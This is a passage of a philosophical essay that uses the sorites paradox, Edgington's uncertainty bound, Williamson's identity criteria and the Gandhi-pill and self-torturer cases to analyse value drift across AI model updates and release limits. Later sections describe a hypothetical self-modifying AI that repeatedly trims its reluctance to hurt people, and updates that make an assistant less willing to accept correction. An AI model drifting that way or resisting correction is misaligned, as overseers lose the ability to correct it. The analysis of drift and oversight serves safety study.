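Another idea is that something drains away a little at each step. Dorothy Edgington worked this out first for uncertainty. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, defines the uncertainty of a statement as 1 minus its probability, and proves a result that she credits to Ernest Adams. If the premises A₁ to Aₙ entail a conclusion C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

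Her proof uses a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Their lengths add to 1.7, so if both lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of two statements, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7. The doubt about the pair is then at most 0.3, the sum of the separate doubts, 0.1 and 0.2. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of statements.

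Premise 2 can be split into 100 premises, one for each update. If the developer has a doubt of 0.01 about each premise, the doubt about whether the assistant still has its original values is at most 0.05 after five updates. After 100 updates, it can be as high as 1, so the argument gives no assurance that the assistant has kept those values.

How much the doubt builds up depends on how the separate doubts are related. If they all come from one suspicion, such as that the test itself is faulty, the total may be no more than 0.01. If they are independent, the total is at most about 0.63, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.37. The total reaches 1 only if the possible failures exclude one another, as in a lottery where each ticket will almost certainly lose but one must win. A sorites series is like the lottery. If the rate only falls, the original values can end at only one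 update, so the possible failures exclude one another and the worst case applies.

It follows that a developer who will accept a total doubt of 0.05 can make five such updates and must then compare the latest version directly with version 0. The doubt about that comparison replaces the doubt accumulated over the five updates.

Edgington later applied the same mathematics to vagueness, using what she calls "verities". Decock and Douven (2017) report that she defines these as degrees of closeness to clear truth, and they try to explain where the degrees come from by looking at how our concepts relate to one another. A vague sentence can be made precise in different ways, and *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto, 2025) instead defines the sentence's degree of truth as the weighted share of those ways on which it is true. If the 40 ways have equal weight, "version 13 has the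 original values" is true to degree 0.975, and the same claim about version 32 is true to degree 0.5.

Edgington's bound provably holds for degrees of this kind. In the lineage, each of the 40 steps in the unclear range fails on exactly one way of drawing the line, so each falls 0.025 short of full truth. These shortfalls add up to 1, which is just enough to get from a true starting point to a false conclusion.

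Keefe objects that this does not explain why the paradox is so convincing. A single step may seem true because it is nearly true. But the general form of premise 2 fails on all 40 ways, so its degree of truth is 0, yet people find it just as convincing. She also points out that we can usually tell how uncertain we are about a claim, complex or simple, but cannot do the same for verities. Her objections count against the theory of vagueness but do not affect the bound on ordinary uncertainty. They also give developers a reason to be careful, because the general claim that half-point updates never change the values looks as harmless as any single approval but is completely false.

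A more radical response, by Elia Zardini, keeps premise 2 and gives up the assumption that valid steps can always be joined into a longer valid argument. This requires changing logic itself, which is a serious drawback. But it describes release decisions fairly accurately, because each approval may be reasonable by itself and the mistake is to combine them.

### The reviewer who walks along the series

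Philosophers also tell the paradox as a story called the *forced march*. A reviewer considers each version in order, starting with version 0, and must say whether it has the original values. No single step seems to justify changing the verdict, but a competent reviewer has to change it somewhere before version 100.

Diana Raffman, a contextualist, suggested in 1994 that the reviewer's way of seeing the series flips when the verdict changes, as it does with an ambiguous picture. Suppose the reviewer passes version 34 and fails version 35. After the flip, version 34 looks changed too, so the reviewer never holds different verdicts on the two at the same time. This would explain why no step seems to matter. It also suggests that if the reviewer went back through the series from version 35, versions that had just passed would now fail, and the verdict might not switch back until version 25. Experiments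 would be needed to show whether real reviewers lag like this or switch early. In either case, the verdict on version 30 would depend on which versions the reviewer had seen before it.

Critics reply that this explains only what happens when someone judges the cases one after another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the paradox concerns a series of heights or rates, which would exist even if nobody judged its members in order. This objection matters less for release decisions, since a release team does go through the versions in order.

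Delia Graff Fara's account, which combines epistemicism with contextualism, helps explain why it is so hard to stop at any one step in a sorites series. She held that what counts as tall or old depends on what matters to the speaker at the time. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard gains little by distinguishing two trees of almost the same height, especially while looking at those two trees. A test that compares each version of an AI system with the next always puts the most similar versions side by side, where a distinction seems least worth making.

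In *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, Tzouvaras (2026) models how someone judges a slowly changing object. An observer who sees the object at two successive moments always gives the same verdict both times. The verdict can change only across a "watching gap", as when you meet a friend after ten years and find that he has gone bald. This result follows largely from how Tzouvaras defines slow change, but it implies that a team that looks at every release, and compares it only with the previous one, would never change its verdict.

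The remedy for all of this is simple. Reviewers should see the versions in random order and without labels, each beside version 0.

### Giving up the phrase

A few philosophers accept that the paradox has no solution. Michael Dummett argued that vague words we apply by observation are incoherent if they must apply equally to things we can't tell apart. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler concluded that words such as "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. On a view like theirs, no version, including version 0, has the original values.

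That is very hard to believe, but it suggests reasonable practical advice. The developer should stop promising that the assistant's values will stay the same and instead promise that its measured rate will not fall below a stated level. This would reduce the vagueness without removing it. Endicott (1997) argues in a thesis on legal language that vagueness can't be eliminated from law, and a release policy has the same difficulty, because someone still has to decide whether an upbeat summary that leaves out one unwelcome figure counts as misleading the user.

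### Parfit's spectrum

Derek Parfit constructed a similar series of cases for persons. In each case of his Combined Spectrum, surgeons replace some proportion of his cells in a single operation, and the more they replace, the less the resulting person is like him. The cases range from replacing nothing, after which the person who wakes up is Parfit, to destroying his whole body and making a replica of Greta Garbo, who is clearly someone else. In his simpler Physical Spectrum, the new cells are exact duplicates of his own, so everyone in the series is just like him.

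If there were a sharp borderline, replacing just a few more cells would determine whether Parfit or a stranger woke up. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, finds this hard to believe. He adds that nobody could discover such a line, because everyone in the Physical Spectrum would wake up inclined to believe that they were Parfit. He concludes that in some of the middle cases, the question "Would that person be me?" has no answer and is *empty*, meaning that we could know everything that happened without answering it. There is only one course of events, and the question is about how to describe it. Similarly, if you already know that several trees are growing together on a hill, learning that they are a copse tells you only how the word "copse" is used.

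Each of his cases is a separate operation on the same original person, not a stage in a history like a version in a lineage. A developer could build the same kind of series by making 100 alternative models directly from version 0. The first would take 1% of its tendencies from a rival company's model, the second 2%, and so on. Model 50 would have half of version 0's tendencies and half of the rival's. It would not come from a long chain of updates, but it would still be unclear whether it had version 0's values. Comparing each model directly with the original therefore prevents drift from going unnoticed but does not remove the vagueness.

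Parfit thought most people would accept that such questions can be empty when they concern nations or machines, and would resist the idea only in their own case. It is hard to believe that there might be no answer to whether you will feel tomorrow's pain. We have no similar reason to resist saying that there is no answer for model 50.

But whether a model has kept its values is an empty question only if we already know the other facts. As Parfit says, people who ask whether they are about to die are seldom asking about words, because they usually don't know what will happen to their bodies. Similarly, no value profile covers every tendency of a model, so more testing would usually answer part of the question. It would be a mistake to call the question empty to avoid testing.

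### Is every limit on drift arbitrary?

If there is no real boundary, a 10-point limit may look arbitrary. Version 20 is exactly 10 points below version 0 and passes, while version 21 is half a point lower and fails. If nothing important changes between them, the developer may seem to have no reason to approve one and refuse the other, or to have a limit at all.

Raffman's later work offers part of an answer. Suppose someone has to say which ages are old, going down from 90 to 50. They may stop calling them old at 70, 67 or 65, but they must stop before 50. Each stopping place is arbitrary, and a person who stops elsewhere makes no mistake, whereas anyone who missed a real boundary would be wrong. So a developer can be required to stop somewhere even if no single place is the right one.

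The purpose of a limit can narrow the choice further. Suppose the assistant meets 1,000 cases a day in which misleading the user would be convenient, and a team can find and correct up to 140 misleading answers a day. Version 0 gives 40. The team can keep up as long as the assistant avoids misleading the user in at least 86% of cases, which is 10 points below version 0's rate. The team's capacity justifies this limit, regardless of where the original values end.

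*STABLE* (2026), a method for training a classifier on one task after another, applies the same kind of reasoning to the model's parameters. A classifier gives each possible class a score and picks the highest, so a correct answer stays correct as long as its score is ahead of the others. *STABLE* assumes that, near the solution the model has inherited, each score changes by at most L per unit of distance the parameters move. A lead of m then survives any move shorter than m/(2L), and limiting movement to less than that distance keeps the answer correct. However, the inherited solution changes with each new task. A developer who started measuring again from each new solution, and ignored the part of the lead already lost, would be back to a stepwise test.

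These reasons do not determine an exact limit. With a limit of 10.5 points, there could be 145 misleading answers a day, and five would go uncorrected, though the team might manage all 145 on a good day. A critic can therefore begin a new sorites by arguing that if a limit is acceptable, so is one that is half a point looser, and so, after enough steps, is a limit of 50 points. But at 50 points there would be 540 misleading answers a day, and 400 of them would go uncorrected. The developer therefore still needs a limit, even though its exact place is partly arbitrary. Since several numbers would do about equally well, the developer loses little by choosing one in advance and keeping to it, and doing so makes it easier to resist allowing just one more update.

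Edgington makes a different objection, that sharp lines put unlike cases together and separate similar ones. Suppose believing something means thinking it more likely than not. One sailor is almost certain that there will be no storm, and takes the boat out. Another thinks a storm slightly less likely than not, and stays ashore. A third thinks it slightly more likely than not. By this definition, the first two believe there will be no storm and the third does not, although the second and third hardly differ. A 10-point limit likewise puts version 20 with version 0 and separates it from version 21. The objection is much weaker if the developer publishes the rate along with the verdict.

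A middle zone, in which people review a version before its release, still has sharp lines at its edges. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own, so extra categories only postpone the problem. The 90% and 70% figures used earlier for the clear cases were also a choice. A review zone can still be worthwhile, because a mistake at its upper edge leads only to an unnecessary review.

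A limit chosen for its usefulness may also not match what people mean by "the original values". Fine invents a word, "nice", that applies to numbers above 15 and does not apply to numbers below 13. Deciding that 14 is nice extends the word's meaning, but deciding that 20 is not nice would change it. In the lineage, a limit at version 20 falls in the unclear range and so extends the meaning of "the original values". But if the team could correct 400 answers a day, it could cope with every version up to 72, whose rate is 60%. Version 72 might then be safe to release, but it would be false to tell customers that it had the original values.

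Even a limit inside the unclear range settles whether values have changed only for people who know about the limit. Keefe describes such stipulations as narrowing, within a particular context, the ways of making a word precise. A customer who reads that the assistant's values "have not changed", without seeing the 10-point limit, may have a limit of 7 in mind and would not be misusing the words.

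## Sorting five versions into groups with the same values

A published limit determines whether any two versions count as having the same values, but the results for different pairs may be inconsistent. Suppose the developer announces that two versions have the same values if the rates at which they decline to mislead users are at most 10 percentage points apart, and each of the next four updates lowers the rate by 8 points. Versions 0 to 4 have rates of 96%, 88%, 80%, 72% and 64%, so only neighboring versions are within the limit. Version 1 therefore has the same values as both version 0 and version 2, but versions 0 and 2 have different values.

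A developer may want to sort versions into groups with the same values, perhaps so that one expensive safety review can cover each group. The 10-point limit makes this difficult. If each version belongs to exactly one group, and version 1 shares a group with both version 0 and version 2, then versions 0 and 2 must share a group too. But they can each be within 10 points of version 1 and still be more than 10 points apart.

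### Luce's cups of coffee

Economists have the same problem with indifference. They usually assume that it is transitive, which lets them sort options into groups of equally good ones. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) drops this assumption because people can't detect very small differences in how good things are.

Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The drinker is given 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before, and is indifferent between any cup and the next, but prefers the first to the last. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would have to like all the cups equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) retells the example with 1,000 cups that differ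 by single grains.

Neither the drinker nor the developer with the 10-point limit is confused. A problem arises only when someone treats closeness as a criterion of identity, as De Clercq and Horsten (2005) explain in *Closer*. Applied to values, such a criterion would read: "The values of version x are the values of version y if and only if x and y are within 10 points of each other." The first half states an identity, and identity is transitive, so the relation in the second half must be transitive too.

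### Williamson's repairs

Timothy Williamson (1990) developed a method for repairing criteria like this one. In the introduction to *Identity and Discrimination*, he says the aim is to turn approximate criteria of identity into exact ones. The method replaces the faulty relation with a transitive one as close to it as possible, and it can work in two directions.

To approximate similarity from above, we find the smallest transitive relation that includes every similar pair. Versions 0 and 1 are similar, and so are 1 and 2, so we have to add the pair 0–2. Versions 2 and 3 are similar, so we have to add 0–3 and 1–3, and so on until all five versions are in one group. Four of the ten pairs were similar to begin with, so this adds the other six. The smallest such relation always exists and is unique. It is the continuity criterion, since two versions share a group whenever a chain of small updates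 links them.

We approach similarity from below by looking for a transitive relation that includes no dissimilar pair and that we cannot enlarge without adding one. No group can contain three versions, because two of them would be at least 16 points apart. This leaves three possible groupings, each separating two similar pairs. Any of the three would make the similarity criterion transitive, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

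| Grouping | Direction | Dissimilar pairs joined | Similar pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0,1,2,3,4} | from above | 6 | 0 |
| {0,1}, {2,3}, {4} | from below | 0 | 2 |
| {0,1}, {2}, {3,4} | from below | 0 | 2 |
| {0}, {1,2}, {3,4} | from below | 0 | 2 |
| {0,1,2}, {3,4} | mixed | 1 | 1 |
| {0,1}, {2,3,4} | mixed | 1 | 1 |

Williamson suggests that it is sometimes reasonable to prefer the grouping with the fewest groups, but all three groupings from below have three groups. According to De Clercq and Horsten, he hesitates between two views of such ties, which match two of the responses to vagueness. On the first view, one grouping is correct but we can't know which. On the second, there is no fact about which grouping is correct, and two versions definitely have the same values only if all the best groupings put them together. No two versions in this lineage meet that condition. For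 example, versions 0 and 1 are together in only two of the three groupings.

### Colors and persons

Carrara and Gaio explain in *On the Logical Adequacy of Identity Criteria* that Williamson works from below if the original relation is clearly necessary for identity, and from above if it is clearly sufficient. Two paint samples that look different can't have the same perceived color, so looking alike is necessary, and we should never join two samples that don't match. Some forms of mental continuity seem to be enough to make someone the same person, so we should never separate two stages of a life linked by such continuity.

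Williamson's example for persons, which Gaio discusses in *Vagueness and Identity. A Granular Approach*, is close to Reid's story of the general. Two stages of a life belong to the same person if they include memories of the same earlier stages. A woman may remember her youth in middle age, and in old age she may remember middle age but not youth. From above, the three stages make one person, but this joins youth and old age, which memory does not link. From below, they make two people, but this separates one pair that memory does link, and there is no reason to divide them before middle age rather than after it. Each method makes one error, so counting errors doesn't settle the matter. Most people would still join the stages, because they are much surer that she survived each period of her life than that she must remember her youth in old age to be the same person.

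Working from above gives much the same result as the chains of memory in Parfit's (1973) account of persons. De Clercq and Horsten think H. P. Grice was probably the first to apply this technique to a philosophical problem, in a 1941 paper on personal identity.

Gaio doubts that shared memory is a good criterion for persons. If two people woke from comas at the same moment, having lost all their memories, they would remember the same earlier stages, namely none, and so would count as one person. A value profile that contains little information has a similar weakness. Two models that refuse every request both decline to mislead in 100% of cases, even if they would behave very differently once they began to answer.

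Values seem more like colors than like persons here. If one version misleads users in 4% of the test cases and another in 36%, they differ in what the profile was meant to capture, even if every update between them was small. De Clercq and Horsten object that working from above "underwrites sorites reasoning". Applied to colors, it would make orange and yellow the same color, and eventually all colors the same. It would likewise count all versions in a lineage of small updates as having the same values, however long the lineage.

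### Mixed groupings and the price of an error

De Clercq and Horsten point out that a plausible relation may be neither necessary nor sufficient for identity. They therefore allow groupings that join some dissimilar pairs and separate some similar ones, and they prefer the grouping with the fewest errors in total. Measured closeness of values can fail in both ways. Two versions that are really 9 points apart may measure 11 points apart because of sampling error, and two that match on the test may differ in ways that nobody measured.

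For versions 0 to 4, the grouping {0,1,2}, {3,4} makes two errors, joining 0 and 2 and separating 2 and 3. No grouping can do better, because any grouping makes at least one error among versions 0, 1 and 2 and at least one among versions 2, 3 and 4, and these two trios have no pair in common. But the groupings from below also make only two errors, so the mixed approach is no improvement in this lineage and only increases the number of groupings tied for best from three to five.

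A mixed grouping does better when most of the versions are close together. In De Clercq and Horsten's example, with five abstract objects, the approach from above makes four errors, the best result from below makes three, and a mixed grouping makes two. Mixed grouping can have the same advantage in a lineage. Suppose six versions have rates of 96%, 92%, 90%, 88%, 84% and 76%. Among the first five, only the 96% and 84% versions are more than 10 points apart, and the 76% version is close only to the 84% one. A single group would make five errors, the best grouping from below would make three, and a mixed grouping that keeps the first five together and puts the last by itself would make two.

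Counting errors in this way treats both kinds as equally bad, but wrongly saying that changed values are the same is usually worse. An old safety review may then cover a version that it shouldn't, and users may rely on an assistant that misleads them far more often than the reviewed one did. A developer that wrongly says similar values are different pays for a review it didn't need and may worry customers about a change they will hardly notice.

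Suppose that wrongly joining a pair costs k times as much as wrongly separating one. For versions 0 to 4, the groupings then cost:

- from below: 2
- mixed: 1 + k
- from above: 6k

The groupings from below have the lowest penalty whenever k is more than 1. The single group has the lowest penalty only if k is less than 1/5, which means an unnecessary review is more than five times as bad as a misplaced assurance. That might be true of a harmless quirk of style, but hardly of a tendency to mislead. Even this comparison is too favorable to the single group, because it gives the same penalty for joining versions 0 and 4, which are 32 points apart, as for joining versions 0 and 2, which are 16 points apart.

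To break ties, De Clercq and Horsten also suggest weighting each pair by how confident we are that its two versions are similar. If the developer is 64% confident that two versions are within the limit, joining them adds a penalty of 0.36 and separating them adds 0.64. Suppose the developer is 95% confident about the pairs 0–1 and 2–3, only 60% confident about 1–2 and 3–4, and certain that all the other pairs are too far apart. Then {0,1}, {2,3}, {4} has a total penalty of 1.3, and the next best grouping has a total of 2. This produces a single best grouping, but it depends on how certain the measurements are and could change when someone repeats the tests.

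### When a new version arrives

A developer also has to label each version before it knows what the next one will be like. De Clercq and Horsten discuss a conservativeness requirement, under which a new item may join an existing group or start a new one, but the old groups stay as they are. Suppose version 5 has a rate of 56%, so that it is similar only to version 4. If the developer had chosen {0,1}, {2,3}, {4}, version 5 can join version 4, and the number of errors stays at two. With any of the other four groupings that had two errors, the number rises to three.

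A simple rule would have led to the lucky choice. The developer compares each new version with the first member of the current group and starts a new group when the new version falls outside the limit. (If rates can rise as well as fall, the developer must compare the new version with every member of the group.) This is a baseline test whose reference version changes only after a failure. Unlike a stepwise test, it leaves a record of the drift, because a customer who sees that version 4 begins the third group knows that the developer has declared a change twice.

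It is hard to believe that a later release could settle whether two earlier versions had the same values, but choosing the grouping with the fewest errors allows this. Before version 5 existed, five groupings tied for the fewest errors, and two of them put versions 1 and 2 together. Once version 5 is included, the fewest errors possible is two, and only {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} achieves it. That grouping separates versions 1 and 2.

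In *Approximating Identity Criteria*, Carrara and Gaio build this kind of dependence into their account. Two color patches may look the same until someone adds other patches that reveal a difference, or until the viewer moves closer. They compare this with a measuring instrument that misses small differences. They recommend fixing the set of things to compare and the level of precision before looking for the best grouping. That is sensible for a fixed set of paint samples, but the set of versions in a lineage grows with every release.

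### Reporting distances instead

The alternative is to give up the groups and keep the numbers. Luce showed that a class of preferences with non-transitive indifference is substantially equivalent to a scale of utility together with a "just noticeable difference". Suzuki states a later result by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes for finite sets of options. If a person's preferences meet three conditions, there is a scale u and a fixed threshold δ such that

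the person prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

One of the conditions is that if someone prefers w to x and x to y, then any other option must be worse than w or better than y. The person is indifferent between two options when they differ by no more than δ. Indifference can therefore be non-transitive even when the options lie on an ordered scale. In the lineage, the scale is the rate, and δ is 10 points. The five rates determine which pairs are similar and also show how far apart the other pairs are, which every grouping leaves out.

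A profile with several parts may not fit on a single scale. In De Clercq and Horsten's example, one object is similar to three others, no two of which are similar to each other. That can't happen with a single rate, because at least two of the three would lie on the same side of the first and so be within the limit of each other. For such profiles, the developer would need to publish a table of the distances between versions.

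Readers also need reference distances to judge whether a distance is large or small. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) provides them for models' outputs, though not for their values. Copies of one model stored at different levels of numerical precision were 0.20 apart on average, and different models were 0.51 apart. With both figures, a reader can tell that a distance of 0.22 is small. If the developer reported how far apart two unaltered copies of the assistant typically score, customers could judge an 8-point fall in the same way.

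*TokenPrint* (2026) scores pairs of models by how similar their outputs are. A random pair from the same lineage scores higher than a random pair from different lineages about 86% of the time. The two sets of scores overlap, so any useful cut-off would misclassify some pairs of each kind, and a reader who saw only the verdicts and not the scores couldn't tell which were close calls.

The developer still has to decide whether to release each new version, but can do so without sorting the versions into groups. It can compare each one with version 0 and apply the 10-point limit to that distance alone. Version 1 passes, and versions 2, 3 and 4 exceed the limit by 6, 14 and 22 points.

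## Gandhi and the pill: when each version approves the next

A limit on the distance from version 0 protects the assistant's values only if somebody keeps applying it. If the assistant helps decide which updates to accept, an update can lower the measured rate and also make the assistant less concerned about the next drop.

Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill. If the pill would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, Gandhi would refuse, because he doesn't want people to die. But if it would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder, he would accept, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody and the money could save lives. He then gets the same offer again.

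The original Gandhi might decide to stop at five pills and $5 million, because he may need at least 95% of his reluctance to murder to be sure of still pursuing his pacifist ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only that 95%, and he doesn't see much wrong with 90%. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with a Gandhi up to 5% more murderous than himself. After twenty rounds of five pills, he has $100 million and no reluctance to murder.

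Every round satisfies the rule that a change is acceptable if the version before it approves. The rule is attractive because it seems to let a system protect its own values. But this kind of approval, like closeness, is not transitive. The original Gandhi approves of 95%-Gandhi, who approves of 90%-Gandhi, but the original does not approve of 90%-Gandhi. Approval would carry over only if each Gandhi accepted whatever the next one accepted, which would mean trusting someone whose values the pills had already changed.

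*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the case to an AI system that improves itself. The system could decide faster if it spent less time checking whether its decisions might hurt people. It is confident that a version with 95% of its reluctance to hurt people would still never hurt anyone, so it makes that cut. The next version makes the same cut, which leaves 90.25% of the original reluctance. After fourteen cuts, less than half remains.

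The same problem can arise without money. In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Stuart Armstrong imagines a series of versions of himself, each of which sees the next as an improvement. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic. Armstrong 2 cares about all humans impartially and wants to care more about animals. The third version extends equal concern to all sentient creatures, the fourth to all living things, the fifth to art and beauty, and the sixth to everything that exists. Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so he sets out to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis. Armstrong does not think better of these final values because they developed from his own. The first version rejects the last, even though each version approves of its successor more strongly than Gandhi does.

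### A judge who changes and a judge who does not

The self-torturer in Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) also accepts a long run of small changes, but for a different reason. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may try out all the settings before choosing to stay at his current one or move up by one for $10,000. He can never move down permanently. Neighboring settings feel the same, so he always prefers to move up and take the money. At setting 1000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

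The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the self-torturer as an example of preferences that are stable but intransitive. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, yet he prefers 0 to 1000, and these preferences stay the same from the first week to the last. Unlike the electric current, Gandhi's pills change what their user wants. If both men were offered the chance to undo everything, the self-torturer would accept at once, but a Gandhi with no reluctance left to kill would have no pacifist reason to.

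A developer that accepts a 2-point fall in each of 20 updates, in return for a better product, is in the self-torturer's position. Its standards haven't changed, and it would be alarmed to learn that the assistant now declines to mislead in only 56% of cases. An assistant that chose its own updates would be in Gandhi's position, and so would a developer that relied on the current assistant to review the next one, even if people signed the release form.

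The self-torturer may also be wrong about the individual steps. If the pain at setting 1000 outweighs $10 million, then on average each step seems to do more harm than $10,000 can make up for. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy for detecting this harm. The self-torturer tries the settings repeatedly in different orders, describes each one every time, and counts how often she used each description. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time, which is evidence of a difference in pain that she can't feel when she compares the two directly.

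Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels right now, not about how she would describe the settings on other occasions. This reply has little force for an AI system, because the rate of misleading answers affects users whether or not a reviewer can tell two versions apart.

Their other objection is more troubling for developers. If each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing a dangerous mutation, every decision to smoke is like the one before, and there is no point at which the next cigarette becomes a worse choice. Some updates may be like this. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault that no test reveals, the thousandth update looks as safe as the first, but the chance that at least one of the thousand introduced such a fault is about 63%. The developer would need to decide beforehand how much total risk to accept, because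 comparing profiles with version 0 would not show when to stop.

### Stopping in time

Alexander proposes setting a limit in advance. The original Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, which he describes as an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line.

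Philosophers most often give the self-torturer similar advice, which White (2017) describes as adopting a reasonable plan about when to stop and then sticking to it. White finds this approach incomplete, and so do Tenenbaum and Raffman. On their view, the self-torturer needs no particular stopping point, as long as he stops before the pain becomes unacceptable. In the same way, someone with a memo to write may surf the web for a while without deciding exactly when to quit.

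That freedom is safe only for someone who still wants what they wanted at the start. A well-known argument for keeping to plans also works only for such a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman holds that a rational planner generally avoids changing a plan in ways they will later regret. This gives the self-torturer a reason to stop, because he can foresee his regret, but Gandhi can foresee that he will have none. By the sixth pill he thinks of his original self as a "stuck-up goody-goody", and he is eager to swear a new oath at 90%. His friend is a better safeguard than his oath, because the friend hasn't taken any pills. Likewise, a limit on an AI system's updates needs to be kept where the updates can't change it.

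Gandhi might manage without a friend if he could predict his own choices. Whether he should take the first pill depends on whether he considers what he could do next or what he would do. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore applies this distinction to Quinn's case. Possibilists say he should take the first step because he could then stop. Actualists say he should refuse if he would go on to the end. Portmore rejects both views and compares only the outcomes someone could reach while responding properly to their reasons. A release team that approves an update because it could always refuse the next one is reasoning like a possibilist.

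Suppose there are exactly 100 pills, and each Gandhi knows what every later Gandhi will choose. Each wants as much money as possible, provided that he ends up no more than 5 points below his current level. Working backward, Gandhi at 5% takes all the remaining pills, because he loses only 5 points. At 6%, one more pill would lead to 0, a loss of 6 points, so he refuses. At 7%, he takes one pill because he knows he will refuse the next. The pattern repeats every 6 points, so he also stops at 12%, 18% and so on up to 96%. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills and earns $4 million, only one pill fewer than with the oath.

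So approval by each predecessor can protect the first version's values if it covers everything the next version will lead to. But a small change or mistake can alter where Gandhi stops. With 99 pills on offer instead of 100, he would stop at 97%. If he misjudged himself at 96% and took one pill too many, he would go on to 90%. The reasoning also starts from the last pill, so it would not work without one, and AI development has no planned last update.

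*Schelling Shifts* points out that an AI system changing one of its values would have to predict how the change affects a more intelligent version's willingness to change that value again. The effect might not appear until ten versions later. One commenter replied that almost any AI system would want to avoid value drift, so researchers don't need to solve the problem in advance, except perhaps for systems that begin well below human ability. The reply is reasonable about motives, but the original Gandhi also wants to remain a pacifist, and he is mistaken about what his successors will do.

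### AI generations that build their successors

Several proposals for safe AI rely on each generation checking or training the next. The argument for them is inductive. If the first generation is safe, and every safe generation produces another safe one, then all of them are safe. The second premise has the same form as the inductive premise of the sorites paradox, and whether it is true depends on what each generation passes on.

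Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the strictest case in 2013. Their agents act only when they can prove that an action serves their goal, and this rule also applies to building a successor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for help with this research, says that a set of properties "tiles" if their presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change them. Having exactly the same goal is transitive, so if every generation has the same goal as the one before, the hundredth has the same goal as the first, and no drift can build up.

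The difficulty is justifying trust in the successor's reasoning. An encyclopedia entry on the problem, *tiling agents*, explains that the original agent would have to prove that whatever its successors conclude is true. If they use the same proof system, that system has to prove, for every statement S, that if it can prove S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about S can already prove S. A system that proved it about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent could instead give each successor a weaker proof system, whose reliability it can prove, but repeating this would use up the available strength after a fixed number of generations.

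Later work relaxes the demand for proof. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that can't perfectly predict its own future choices. The agent can show only that no self-modification is better by more than its prediction error. To preserve its goal reliably, it has to reduce that error towards zero as it learns. According to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, Demski is currently studying when one reasoner should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents AI progress.

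For induction by tiling to work, every successor must have exactly the same goal, and every predecessor must have good grounds for trusting its successor's reasoning. Trained language models don't meet the first condition, at least as developers now describe them. A rate of 94% is close to 96%, but small differences like this can add up over many versions until the last is far from the first.

Paul Christiano calls a system *corrigible* if it helps people notice and correct its mistakes. He argues that a roughly corrigible system will help make itself more corrigible, because the people it serves want that. Corrigibility would then be an *attractor*, a state that a repeated process tends towards from many starting points. Errors would shrink from one generation to the next, so each generation would not need to copy the last exactly.

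Suppose each new generation adds an error of 2 points, always in the same direction, and then corrects half of the error it can see. If it compares itself with a fixed target, the total error after n + 1 generations is

eₙ₊₁ = (eₙ + 2) / 2.

The total drift approaches 2 points but never exceeds that. If a new generation compares itself only with its predecessor, it can detect only the latest 2 points of drift. It corrects 1 and leaves the other permanently.

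| Generation | No correction | Half corrected towards the predecessor | Half corrected towards a fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |

Self-correction therefore limits drift only if errors are measured against something that doesn't drift with the system. In Christiano's proposal, they are measured against what the people in charge want. For the induction to work, each generation must correct at least as much error as it adds once the error reaches some tolerable level, and no single update may push the system so far that it begins to resist correction. People must also still be able to say what they want, and the system must not have changed what that is. Gandhi's case is the opposite, because each loss of his reluctance to murder weakens his resistance to the next. An update that made an assistant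 slightly less willing to accept correction would act like one of his pills.

In 2025, Joshua Clymer proposed a less ambitious goal than working out how to align systems far more capable than people. Safety researchers could aim to hand their work to AI agents at least as trustworthy as themselves, and those agents would then deal with the next generation. This induction would also work if every handover met that standard, because "at least as trustworthy as" is transitive. But some statistical approval rules allow a small loss at each handover, and those losses could add up again, because "about as trustworthy as" is not transitive.

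An agent good enough to check its immediate successor may not be good enough to check a much more capable one, so each generation must be willing and able to judge the next, and must delay the handover if it can't. Small doubts about each handover also add up over a long series, as they do for updates. If systems generally lose good values after enough modifications, as Clymer and others have suggested, passing the same tests as their predecessors would not be enough, and trustworthy agents would have to actively counteract drift.

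### Does a fixed starting point forbid moral learning?

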